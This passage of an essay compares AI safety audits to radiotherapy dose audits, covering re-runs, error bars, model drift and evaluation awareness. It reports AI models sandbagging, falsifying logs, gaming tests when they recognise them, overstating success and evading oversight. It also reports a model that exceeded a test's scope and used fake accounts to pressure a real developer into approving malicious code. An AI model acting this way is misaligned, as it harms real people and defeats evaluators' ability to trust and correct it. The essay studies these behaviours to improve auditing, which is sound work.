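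Suppose a developer sets its threshold for concern on a hacking test at 0.30, reports a score of 0.15, and concludes that the model is not dangerous. An auditor who copies every condition and also gets about 0.15 has shown that the developer calculated its score correctly and reported it honestly. If the auditor gets 0.35 instead, the developer either made an error or failed to document something important.

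Suppose the auditor then builds a better scaffold, allows more computing time and gets 0.40. The developer's 0.15 may still be correct under the original settings, but the developer's conclusion is wrong, because a capable attacker could do what the auditor did. If the auditor had run only this second test, the developer could reply that the settings were different, and nobody would know whether the 0.15 was correct.

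If an auditor using a different method got a lower score, say 0.10, it would mean little, because the auditor may have elicited the model less well. Harder elicitation is therefore most useful when the developer has concluded that a model lacks an ability. If the developer already assumes the model has it, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5.1 and biological weapons, another high score would change little.

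It is probably most useful for the auditor to start by running a small sample of tasks under the developer's exact conditions. Once the scores agree, the auditor can improve one condition at a time and measure the effect of each change. ARC Prize's two runs of GPT-6 Astra show how informative even a single change can be. Epoch AI has begun something similar with mathematical problems that nobody had solved. Its *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a fixed scaffold and four runs per problem, with plans for later experiments that copy techniques from recent AI discoveries.

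An auditor should randomly choose some of the evaluations it repeats. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors usually repeat results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. That is a reasonable way to save money, but it would miss some of the worst errors. If a faulty grading script turned a score of 0.50 into 0.05, the result would look safely low and nobody would pick it for a re-run.

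If there is only enough money for one kind of test, and the developer claims that its model is not dangerous, harder elicitation is usually more useful than repeating the developer's test under the same conditions. Repeating the test could confirm the score precisely without showing whether someone more determined could get the model to do the dangerous thing.

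## How much disagreement counts, and what follows

Even under identical conditions, an outside evaluator's score will rarely match the developer's exactly. The fourth condition of the argument from analogy is that auditors can tell real disagreement from noise, and that real disagreement leads to correction. Dosimetry auditors have a fixed limit of 5% and a routine for following up results beyond it. AI evaluators could adopt a similar routine fairly easily, but they have no agreed limit, and a re-run of a few hundred tasks can usually detect only gaps much larger than 5%.

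### Where the 5% comes from

Part of the reason is medical. In 1976 the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements called for doses to be accurate to within 5%, and in some cases 2%. Castro, García-Vicente and colleagues note in *Study of the uncertainty in the determination of the absorbed dose* (2008) that the Commission didn't specify how often treatments had to meet this standard. Other researchers have since proposed 3.3% or 3.5% for the more sensitive cases. According to *Impact of CT calibration curves on radiotherapy planning using diagnostic CT scans*, the 5% limit is still widely accepted as a balance between clinical need and technical feasibility.

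Small errors matter because the effects of radiation change steeply with dose. According to the IAEA's report on accuracy in radiotherapy, a 1% change in dose in the middle of the dose-response curve typically changes the share of tumours controlled by 1.5–2.5 percentage points, and the share of patients with late damage to healthy tissue by 2–6 points. A beam that delivers 5% too little could therefore leave about ten more patients in every hundred with uncontrolled tumours. A 5% overdose could in principle harm more people, but doctors choose doses that keep serious complications rare, and the curve is flatter at those doses.

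The IAEA considers 1–2% a reasonable target for errors that shift every patient's dose in the same direction, as a wrong calibration does. A beam that is off by 4% can still pass a mailed audit, even though its error is at least twice that target. Auditors accept this because a tighter limit would produce too many false alarms.

### False alarms and missed errors

If the dosimeter system has a standard deviation of 1.5%, a 5% limit is 3.3 standard deviations from a perfect result. Noise alone would exceed that limit about 0.09% of the time, or 180 times in the 210,167 audits that Kry and colleagues pooled. The table gives the same calculation for other limits, along with the chance of catching a beam that is off by 5%.

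| Limit | Standard deviations | False alarms if all 210,167 beams were perfect | Chance of catching a 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 38,300 | 98% |
| 3% | 2.0 | 9,600 | 91% |
| 5% | 3.3 | 180 | 50% |
| 5.5% | 3.7 | 50 | 37% |

Auditors using a 2% limit would send physicists to investigate tens of thousands of beams that had no errors. They rarely do this with a 5% limit, but they miss half of all errors of exactly 5%. They catch about 98% of 8% errors.

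The last row shows the effect of the rounding that Kry and colleagues used, which is why they expected 50 false alarms instead of 180. If two auditors disagree about a result of 0.947 because only one of them rounds, the measurement can't show which verdict is right, since the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.92 to 0.98.

These calculations depend heavily on the standard deviation. With the separate figures for IROC Houston (1.7%) and Radiation Dosimetry Services (1.3%), we would expect about 145 false alarms, or 11% instead of 4% of the failures the two services found. Either way, noise explains only a small part of the failures.

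A careful physicist's calibration also has some uncertainty, which Castro and colleagues put at about 1.3% for X-ray beams and 1.5% for electron beams. If these errors were independent of the auditor's, they would combine with the dosimeter's noise to push about 0.8% of results past the rounded limit, but only 0.63% failed. Hospitals and auditors therefore probably share some of the uncertainty, for example in published correction factors, and the shared part cancels when they compare doses.

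The Australian service sets its limits at three times the standard deviation of its measurement, which gives 3.9% for X-ray beams and 5.1% for electron beams. AI evaluators could adopt this rule without knowing anything about harm, but they would first have to know how noisy their own measurements are.

### What happens after a failed result

The auditor first phones or emails the hospital's physicist to ask what the hospital did, then reviews the calibration worksheets and other documents. Houston can also compare the hospital's beam data with its own measurements of several thousand X-ray beams. Ibbott and colleagues say it has sorted these measurements into 96 combinations of manufacturer, model and energy. Machines of the same model behave much alike, so an unusual figure often shows where the mistake is.

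After a failed audit, the hospital usually irradiates a second set of dosimeters. A sound beam has about a one in 1,200 chance of failing a single audit at the 5% limit, and less than a one in a million chance of failing two in a row if the errors are independent. A second failure therefore practically rules out noise, although the physicist may have repeated a mistake in setting up the dosimeter. If nobody can explain the discrepancy, an expert visits and measures the beam. The IAEA has standard procedures for these visits.

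Follow-up takes much of an auditor's time. IAEA slides on the International Radiation Protection Association's website show 538 follow-ups among 5,491 beams checked from 2000 to 2011, or about one in ten. Measurement noise alone would have caused about five follow-ups.

Auditors sometimes investigate results that passed, which is how they found eight of the 29 confirmed errors described earlier. Repeated audits make this possible. Suppose a beam reads 4% high on average over four yearly audits, and each result passes. The average has a standard deviation of 0.75%, so 4% is more than five standard deviations from zero.

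Kry and colleagues call hospitals not reporting the causes of discrepancies a major limitation of remote audits. Without that explanation, the auditor may see that a hospital's next result is fine, but can't warn other hospitals about the mistake.

### How far two AI scores can differ by chance

A language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and one set of tasks may happen to be harder than another. Suppose that a developer and an outside evaluator each give a model 500 tasks, with no tasks in common, and that its true success rate is 30%. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is:

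√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 500) = 0.029

In 95% of such comparisons, the scores will differ by up to 1.96 times this amount, or 5.7 percentage points. The developer could report 30% and the evaluator 35% without either having made a mistake.

Using the same tasks narrows the range of disagreement to expect by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the variance that comes from the choice of questions from the variance in a model's answers to a given question. If both sides test the same model on the same questions under the same conditions, question difficulty affects both scores equally and cancels when they are compared. The remaining variation comes from the model's answers, and averaging over more attempts at each question reduces it.

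In one of Miller's examples, the answers account for two thirds of the variance. The next table applies that split to the 500 tasks.

| Tasks in the two runs | Attempts per task, each side | Standard deviation of the difference | 95% range for a chance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 1 | 2.9 points | ±5.7 points |
| Different | 10 | 1.8 points | ±3.6 points |
| Same | 1 | 2.4 points | ±4.6 points |
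| Same | 10 | 0.75 points | ±1.5 points |
| Same | 28 | 0.45 points | ±0.9 points |

The split will vary between evaluations, but the pattern seems common. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when both models had the same questions, variation in answers usually mattered more than the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 points before the gap was statistically significant. Using the same questions and averaging over many answers reduced this to 2–4 points.

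To plan a re-run, an evaluator also needs to know how likely it is to catch a gap of a given size. Miller's formula for the number of tasks is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²/K + σ²/K) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect, σ² is the variance in answers to the same task, and K is the number of attempts each side makes at a task. ω² covers real differences in which tasks are hard for the two models, and is zero in a perfect re-run. z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Under the assumptions in the table, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 880 tasks with one attempt per side, or 220 with four. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does similar calculations.

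Matching a mailed audit would take many more tasks. For a score of 30%, a relative gap of 5% is only 1.5 points. For that gap to equal 3.3 standard deviations, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs must be 0.45 points. Two runs on different tasks would then need about 20,700 tasks each. Very few safety evaluations have close to that many.

The same 500 tasks with 28 attempts each would give the same precision (last row of the table). That is feasible for short questions but expensive for long tasks. The cheaper of ARC Prize's two runs of GPT-6 Astra cost $19,000, so 28 runs at that price would cost about $530,000. The developer would also have to make 28 attempts at each task. If it had made only one, the range would still be about ±3.3 points however many the evaluator made.

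### When the error bars are wrong

A test with 500 questions may contain much less information than 500 independent questions. Miller describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, so the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. The test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. Safety evaluations that reword one harmful request in many ways have the same problem.

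*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small. If so, an auditor who set a 95% limit using these standard errors would raise a false alarm in roughly a quarter to two fifths of sound comparisons, instead of one in twenty. A strict re-run might raise fewer false alarms, because it holds constant some sources of variation, such as the prompt and the grader.

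An evaluator can check whether the error bars are wide enough by running the whole test twice on the same model. The model hasn't changed, so if the two scores often differ by more than the error bars allow, the error bars are too small. Dosimetry auditors use reference irradiations for much the same purpose.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce the noise, because doing so changes what the test measures. In one of his examples, lowering the temperature to zero raises the average score from 67% to 75%. Some noise would remain anyway, since how a provider batches requests can change the answers.

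The right error bars also depend on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator checking whether a developer reported its score correctly needs only the first. A claim that a model can't help with hacking concerns the second, which has wider error bars. Two runs on the same 500 tasks could therefore agree closely and still leave a lot of doubt about the model's hacking ability.

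### Behaviours that rarely occur

Many safety evaluations look for behaviour that a model shows very rarely, such as sabotaging its user's work. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a perfect score in 1,000 trials can't rule out rates up to roughly that level. At 0.3%, a model that handled a million tasks a day would misbehave in 3,000 of them.

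A re-run that also finds no failures adds little, because the combined 2,000 trials only reduce the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.15%. Suppose instead that the evaluator sees three failures where the developer saw none. If the true failure rate were the same in both runs, a split that uneven would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The evaluator would need to see six failures to the developer's none before that chance fell below 5%.

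For rare behaviours, following up each failure therefore makes more sense than comparing rates. One well-documented case of sabotage disproves a claim that a model never does it, even when the two rates are statistically indistinguishable.

### Why AI has no agreed tolerance

Better statistics can show whether a gap is real, but someone still has to decide whether it is large enough to matter. AI has no counterpart to the clinical data that link a 5% error in dose to a rough number of patients harmed. If a model's score on a hacking test rises from 30% to 35%, no data show how many more successful attacks would follow. Another problem, raised in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), is that accuracy scores count all failures equally, although their severity varies enormously.

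The importance of a gap also depends on how close the score is to the developer's threshold, so one fixed tolerance for different tests would make little sense. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one virology task, just above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. If that score came from 100 independent questions (an invented number), a sound re-run would fall below 0.80 about four times in ten. A re-run score of 0.79 would therefore be a reason to treat the model as too close to the threshold to call, not evidence of an error. On the virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58 against a threshold of 0.221, so even a 20-point error would not have changed the conclusion.

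In radiotherapy, too much and too little radiation can both seriously harm a patient, so a symmetrical limit is reasonable. In AI safety evaluations, underestimating a dangerous ability is usually worse than overestimating it, because the developer may release a model that helps someone carry out an attack, rather than add unnecessary safeguards or delay a useful product.

An evaluator could use uneven limits for this reason. It might follow up any re-run at least two standard deviations more worrying than the developer's score, but follow up a more reassuring one only if the difference exceeded 3.3 standard deviations. In a system card with 50 scores, chance alone would trigger about one follow-up of the first kind. That is acceptable if the first steps of a follow-up take little effort, and much better than the two or three false alarms per card that a symmetrical 95% limit would produce.

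Official guidance gives no numerical threshold for how much disagreement counts. NIST set out draft practices in January 2026, described in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. They include giving confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying claims accordingly, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft and advises outside evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the EU. It recommends repeating trials, reporting error bars and calculating how many tasks an evaluation needs. It also tells evaluators to compare their results with the developer's and investigate "substantial discrepancies", but does not say how large those are.

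The Network's reason for this comparison is almost the opposite of a dosimetry auditor's. Providers sometimes serve a degraded version of a model, and a score well below the developer's can alert the evaluator to this. The evaluator treats the developer's score as the reference and looks for a fault in its own set-up. That is sensible advice, but an evaluator who always assumed the developer was right could never find a developer's error. The guidance also doesn't cover interpreting results or testing safeguards, AI agents or how models tend to behave.

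Even an agreed tolerance would be easy to abuse if developers passed whenever the evaluator found no significant difference. With 50 different tasks in each run and a 30% success rate, the chance range is ±18 points, so almost any developer would pass. The evaluator should instead fix the largest acceptable gap in advance, and pass a score only if the whole 95% range around the observed gap lies inside it. If that limit is 5 points, scores up to 3.5 points apart would pass with 500 shared tasks and ten attempts at each. With one attempt at each, scores would have to be within 0.4 points of each other, so the evaluator would have good reason to run more attempts.

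### A follow-up procedure for AI

A procedure modelled on radiotherapy could start with cheap checks and move to expensive ones only if the disagreement remained:

1. Before the re-run, both sides agree on the limits and the number of attempts. The evaluator tests its error bars by running the evaluation twice on the same model.
2. If the scores differ by more than the limit, the evaluator asks for the developer's settings and full logs before revealing which score was higher. Otherwise the developer might look only for mistakes that moved its score in a convenient direction. The Network's guidance already tells evaluators to keep most of the necessary records, including the model's inputs and outputs, the grader's logs, the prompts, and the versions of the model and code.
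3. Each side grades the other's raw answers with its own script. This costs little and separates mistakes in marking from differences in what the model did.
4. Both sides make fresh attempts at the tasks on which they disagreed most, and at a random sample of the others. They should judge the gap on the new attempts only, because some of the original disagreements will have been luck.
5. If they still can't explain the gap, staff from both sides run the evaluation together on the developer's systems, changing one setting at a time. This corresponds to the expert's visit.
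6. The developer corrects the score, checks every other evaluation that used the faulty code or setting, and reconsiders any release decision that relied on the result.

The developer should act on the more worrying score until the two sides have explained the gap. The evaluator should keep the case open until it knows the cause, even if the scores agree on a later run. Developers may not want to publish details of their internal software, but they could report causes to a confidential register used to warn others about the same type of mistake.

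## Whether the thing measured stays the same

The fifth condition of the argument from analogy is that the measured quantity does not change between checks or because of the check. Radiotherapy beams meet this condition well enough for yearly audits. When a hospital fails a mailed audit, its physicist can irradiate a second set of dosimeters because the beam still delivers much the same dose. The analogy is weakest on this condition because AI models meet it very poorly.

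### How a beam drifts

Beam output does change. Half the atoms in a cobalt-60 source decay every 5.27 years, so the output after t years is:

D(t) = D(0) × 0.5^(t ÷ 5.27)

The output falls by about 12% a year. A physicist who forgot to update the figure for five months would give patients about 5% too little radiation. But the decay rate is constant, so anyone can calculate next month's output today.

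Accelerators are less predictable because their output drifts as parts age, and the internal detector that counts monitor units can change its response. Hospitals therefore check the output every treatment day with a simple instrument. Parts also fail suddenly, and physicists sometimes introduce new errors after passing a first audit. So in radiotherapy too, a pass is valid only for a limited time.

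None of these changes depends on the audit, because the dosimeter does not affect the machine's output. The staff, however, know they are irradiating an audit capsule and may take extra care over the set-up.

A model's results can change for four reasons: chance, changes to the system after the test, better elicitation, and the model's belief that someone is testing it. Radiotherapy has rough counterparts to the first two.

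### Variation between runs

A dose of 2 Gy comes from so many photons that chance differences between them average out. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, and one unusual choice early in a run can change the rest of it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

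If the true rate was nine in 43, an evaluator who ran the test five times would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But the rate itself may be stable, in which case more runs would measure it more precisely, though they would not help with the other three problems.

### Changes after the test

Developers change their models much more often than hospitals change their machines, and nobody can calculate the effect beforehand. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, compares a version of the model o3 from late in its capability training with the version OpenAI released after safety training. Between the earlier version and the released one, the share of runs with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in a test that pushed the model to falsify logs, but rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in a test that gave it a reason to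 do badly on a set of questions.

An evaluator who had tested only the earlier version would have been much too pessimistic about the first behaviour and too optimistic about the second. Outside evaluators often get early versions, and they can't safely treat their results as a worst case that later safety training can only improve, because the second behaviour was worse in the later version.

Developers also change the system around a model. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions. Any earlier evaluation of the complete system had covered safeguards that OpenAI no longer used. A change can also make a system riskier, for example if the developer gives an agent access to email it lacked during the test.

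If new versions kept coming every ten weeks, as Claude Fable 5.2 did after 5.1, a yearly audit would cover about one in five.

### Better elicitation

A result can go out of date even when the developer has changed nothing, if someone finds a better way to use the model. This doesn't happen with a beam, because no new technique makes the same 100 monitor units deliver twice the dose. UK AISI has tested more than 30 leading systems, and its trends report notes that scaffolding is still a key factor in extending what they can do, according to the trade association techUK.

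A newly published scaffold can take a model past a developer's threshold months after the model is released. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. The developer can't do this for copies people have already downloaded, so it should leave a larger margin below the threshold before releasing a model for download.

Critics sometimes doubt the elicitation from the start. *ChatGPT Agent*, from ailabwatch, calls it "dubious" in the tests behind OpenAI's claim that the product of that name had no dangerous abilities in cybersecurity or AI research, and adds that OpenAI never made clear what results would have worried it. Outsiders therefore had little reason to rely on OpenAI's claim, though this does not prove that the product had those abilities.

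### Evaluation awareness is not sandbagging

A model can recognise a test (evaluation awareness) and still do its best. It can also underperform on purpose (sandbagging) because a user told it to, without working out anything about its situation. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, the test underestimates a bad tendency. This is different from sandbagging, which makes a test underestimate an ability.

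*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports that models distorted information less, took fewer risky actions, and underperformed slightly more when researchers told them they were being evaluated. All three changes made the models look safer, but underperformance on a test for dangerous abilities only makes the result less accurate.

Current models show a lot of evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how a model behaves rather than what it can do. The figure measures how often the model raised the possibility, not how often it was convinced of it or acted on it.

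Anthropic's own figure for the same model, 43%, counts only transcripts in which the awareness appeared to influence a concrete choice. As cheema explains, that judgement draws on readings of the model's internal activity. By the same measure, the figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The 96% and the 43% are compatible, since a model could raise the possibility in almost every transcript but have it affect a choice in fewer than half.

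OpenAI found that a model can become more aware of being tested without anyone intending it. During o3's capability training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. But the broader habit of "metagaming", OpenAI's term for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given, increased on both kinds of test.

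There is no comparable rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but AISI saw the model write that evaluators were reading its reasoning, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models also changed, going from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

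Such reasoning seems to be much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and in about 0.01% of conversations with its internal coding agent. These samples came from different models and probably missed some cases, so we can't compare them directly with o3's test results. But the difference is large enough that tests probably do put models in a different state from everyday work.

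Agents have also gone looking for how they were being scored, as METR reported in August 2026.

Sandbagging appears to be less common than awareness of being tested. In OpenAI's question test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. The released o3 reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.5% of samples and sandbagged in 10.8%. The scenario is artificial because evaluators don't normally tell a model that a good score will count against it. But developers publish safety policies under which high scores on dangerous tasks can delay a release, and a model could learn about these policies in training. Taylor and colleagues add that bad actors could train a model to defeat tests of its dangerous abilities.

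*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) examines whether a method psychologists use to catch people faking memory loss also works on language models. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. A score of 10 or lower would happen by luck only about once in 7,000 tests, so a person who scores that badly must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. Small models told to underperform instead favoured certain positions in the list of options, whatever the answers were. Always choosing the first option gives a score of about 25 if the correct answers are evenly spread, the same as someone who doesn't know the answers. A more capable model could aim for a believable low score.

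### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Awareness matters for a re-run only if it changes what the model does. Let a be the share of cases in which the model treats its situation as a test. Let r₁ be the rate of bad behaviour in those cases and r₂ the rate in the others. Then:

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Suppose a is 90%, r₁ is 1% and r₂ is 5% (all invented). The developer measures a rate of 1.4%, and so does an outside evaluator who repeats the test correctly. In ordinary use, where a is close to zero, the rate is about 5%. This is another error that both testers share, so it cancels when they compare scores.

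If r₁ equals r₂, the test gives the right answer however often the model recognises it. cheema calls this "evaluation invariance". In these terms, cheema complains that Anthropic publishes something like a but not the difference between r₁ and r₂. Without that difference, an outsider can't tell how large a correction to make.

Comparing transcripts with and without signs of test awareness does not reliably show how that awareness affects a model's behavior, because the prompts that look most artificial may also be the most extreme. Researchers therefore change the model's belief about whether it is being tested and observe the effect, but their results conflict.

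Some experiments found that telling a model it was being evaluated had a large effect. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a programming task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all the models tested.

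Other studies found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues of the "compliance gap", or how much a model's willingness to comply depends on whether its outputs seem to be observed. Only five of 25 models had a gap above one percentage point. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which researchers added or removed statements of awareness in open models' reasoning and saw at most small changes in the answers. But similar edits in an OpenAI study changed how often models acted covertly.

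Some evidence even points in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance. Its performance improved substantially when it was told the correct objective and worsened substantially when it was told a wrong one.

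This may explain part of the conflict. The line peralice added and the note in *Value Leakage* both mentioned a test of behaviour, so they hinted at the objective as well as announcing an evaluation. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that in the open model Qwen3-32B, signs that the model took a prompt for a test of ability predicted more compliance than signs that it took the prompt for a safety test. The apparent purpose of a test probably matters more than whether the model recognises a test at all. The models also differ, and the newest ones may react more strongly, as Fable 5.2 did.

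Until someone separates the effects of improved training and awareness of being evaluated for a particular model, either could explain a good result. After the incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum, they disagree on which of the two is the reason. Repeating the same test would not show which explanation is right.

### Volkswagen's test mode

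In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected the official emissions test. In that test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the test, the car ran its emission controls fully. On the road, it released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

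Any number of honest laboratories could have repeated the official test and passed the cars. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in cars and measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

AI evaluations have the same weakness, but the cause is different. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote a rule for detecting tests, and investigators could look for it in the software. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real work, seems to arise as a by-product of training, and nobody can read the rule the model uses. The car's software also relied on a few signals that a tester could change, whereas a language model may react to any detail of a prompt, such as a company that sounds invented or a password that is too easy to find.

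A road test also let outsiders observe ordinary use, since they could borrow a car and drive it. For an AI model, the records of ordinary use are private conversations, which the developer usually holds.

### Four partial remedies

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI built new tests from failures seen in internal use and found, encouragingly, that a model which improved on them also behaved more safely in production. But realistic tests take work to build, and the next model may detect a test that the last one did not. Four days before Fable 5.2 came out, peralice described the ability to adapt to a test as something current models lacked.

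Making a test more realistic can also be dangerous. AISI left internet access on in its cybersecurity test, and the model attacked real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found in simulated repeats that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. A model can therefore mistake real people for part of a test, as well as recognise a test meant to look real. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

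Records of real use avoid much of the problem because no evaluator has staged the situation. OpenAI uses recent traffic to predict how often a new model will misbehave, but acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such data. Some outside evaluators have found other sources. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 real coding sessions from a public collection and from Transluce, the nonprofit evaluator that did the study. Around 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of evading oversight, and around 2% contained a severe case of overstating success.

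This is probably the closest thing outsiders now have to a test under real conditions. The results depend on who chose to share their sessions. They also come too late to inform the decision to release the model, and they provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. For example, a judgment about whether a model could help with a biological attack should not wait for records of a successful one.

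A third approach is to look inside the model. Researchers record its internal activity on test prompts and on ordinary ones, then look for a direction, v, that separates the two groups. They can subtract some of it while the model works:

h′ = h − c × v

Here h is the list of numbers representing the model's internal state at one point, and c sets the strength of the change. If bad behaviour becomes more common after the change, awareness was probably holding it back. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such a direction existed at some layers of all six open models examined, and that the models' outputs only partly revealed it. Changing h along this direction gave the researchers partial control over awareness.

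This method gets closer to r₂ than any ordinary re-run. But it requires access that few outsiders have, and subtracting v may alter more than awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* warns that the overall rate of awareness can change while the part relevant to safety changes differently or not at all. Researchers also need to know whether their tools detect awareness that doesn't appear in a model's output. To help test this, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to keep its awareness out of its written reasoning, with a marker that gives researchers the right answer for each prompt.

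Developers can't safely train awareness away just by penalising its visible signs. In the log-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% in the late training version of o3 to 2.7% in the released version, and the bad behaviour fell too. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether the model now behaves well for better reasons or has stopped writing down its old ones.

The fourth remedy is to let audit findings expire. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. Periodic audits would cover things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a further review, and automated monitoring would check for smaller changes.

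A certificate under this scheme might name the model version, safeguards, tools and computing budget, and lapse if the developer changed any of them. If every minor fix voided the certificate, developers would rarely hold a valid one. An auditor could instead run a small fixed set of tasks after each minor change and repeat the full evaluation only if the scores moved more than expected. Hospitals' daily output checks work similarly. The comparison is imperfect because a beam's output is a single number, while a model can get worse in one respect and stay the same in every other.

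Expiry works well for changes that somebody can observe. It should also include a fixed end date, because people who have no contact with the developer or the auditor may develop better elicitation. But no date or event marks when a model starts treating tests differently. If the original finding was wrong because the model was already doing so, it was wrong when the auditor signed it.

### Which safety claims survive

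These problems affect some claims much more than others.

| Claim | What can overturn it later | What awareness can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | A new version may lose the ability | Little, if the solution is real |
| The model can't do a dangerous task | A new version or better elicitation | Sandbagging could produce the same result |
| The model misbehaved in a test | A new version may behave differently | The rate in ordinary use may be higher or lower |
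| The model doesn't misbehave | A new version, new tools or unfamiliar situations | Recognising the test could produce the same result |
| A separate filter blocks harmful requests | A changed filter or a new way around it | Little, if the filter works independently of the model |

A demonstrated ability is the most durable finding about a model, because recognising a test doesn't give a model the skill to break into a computer. The evaluator still has to check how the model succeeded. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), the model sometimes recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers. Those successes were poor evidence of search skill, though they demonstrated a different and perhaps more worrying ability.

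A claim that a model lacks an ability can only mean that particular testers had failed to elicit it by a certain date, using a stated amount of effort. That can be enough for a decision if the score is far below the threshold and the testers tried training the model further, which has recovered hidden abilities in experiments. Such a claim should expire sooner than a claim that a model has an ability it has demonstrated.

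Observed misbehaviour is also useful evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take it seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is sensible because Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated. But Hsu and Arnesen's models behaved better in production than in tests, which is a reason not to use the test rate as a forecast.

Claims that a model behaves well are the least secure, because the model may recognise the test and change its behaviour. An outsider who re-runs the test and gets the same score has confirmed that the developer calculated the score correctly and, perhaps, reported it honestly. To support the claim itself, the evaluator needs evidence that test recognition would not affect in the same way, such as records of real use or an experiment on the model's internal state.

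Filters that run separately from the model are most like a radiotherapy beam. A simple classifier that scans requests for signs of weapons work treats the same text much the same whoever sends it. An outsider could send it a few hundred agreed requests weekly, as a hospital checks its beam daily, and would soon notice if the developer had weakened it. People will keep inventing new ways to disguise requests, so the test set would need regular additions.

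## What a pass does not cover

A mailed dosimeter checks a beam in one simple set-up, typically a square field 10 cm wide. The sixth condition of the argument from analogy is that a pass gives information about the situations that matter. A pass in a mailed audit meets this condition because planners use the beam output to calculate every patient's dose. But they also use other numbers that the audit doesn't check, and a hospital in Missouri had some of those badly wrong for five years.

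### The wrong chamber at CoxHealth

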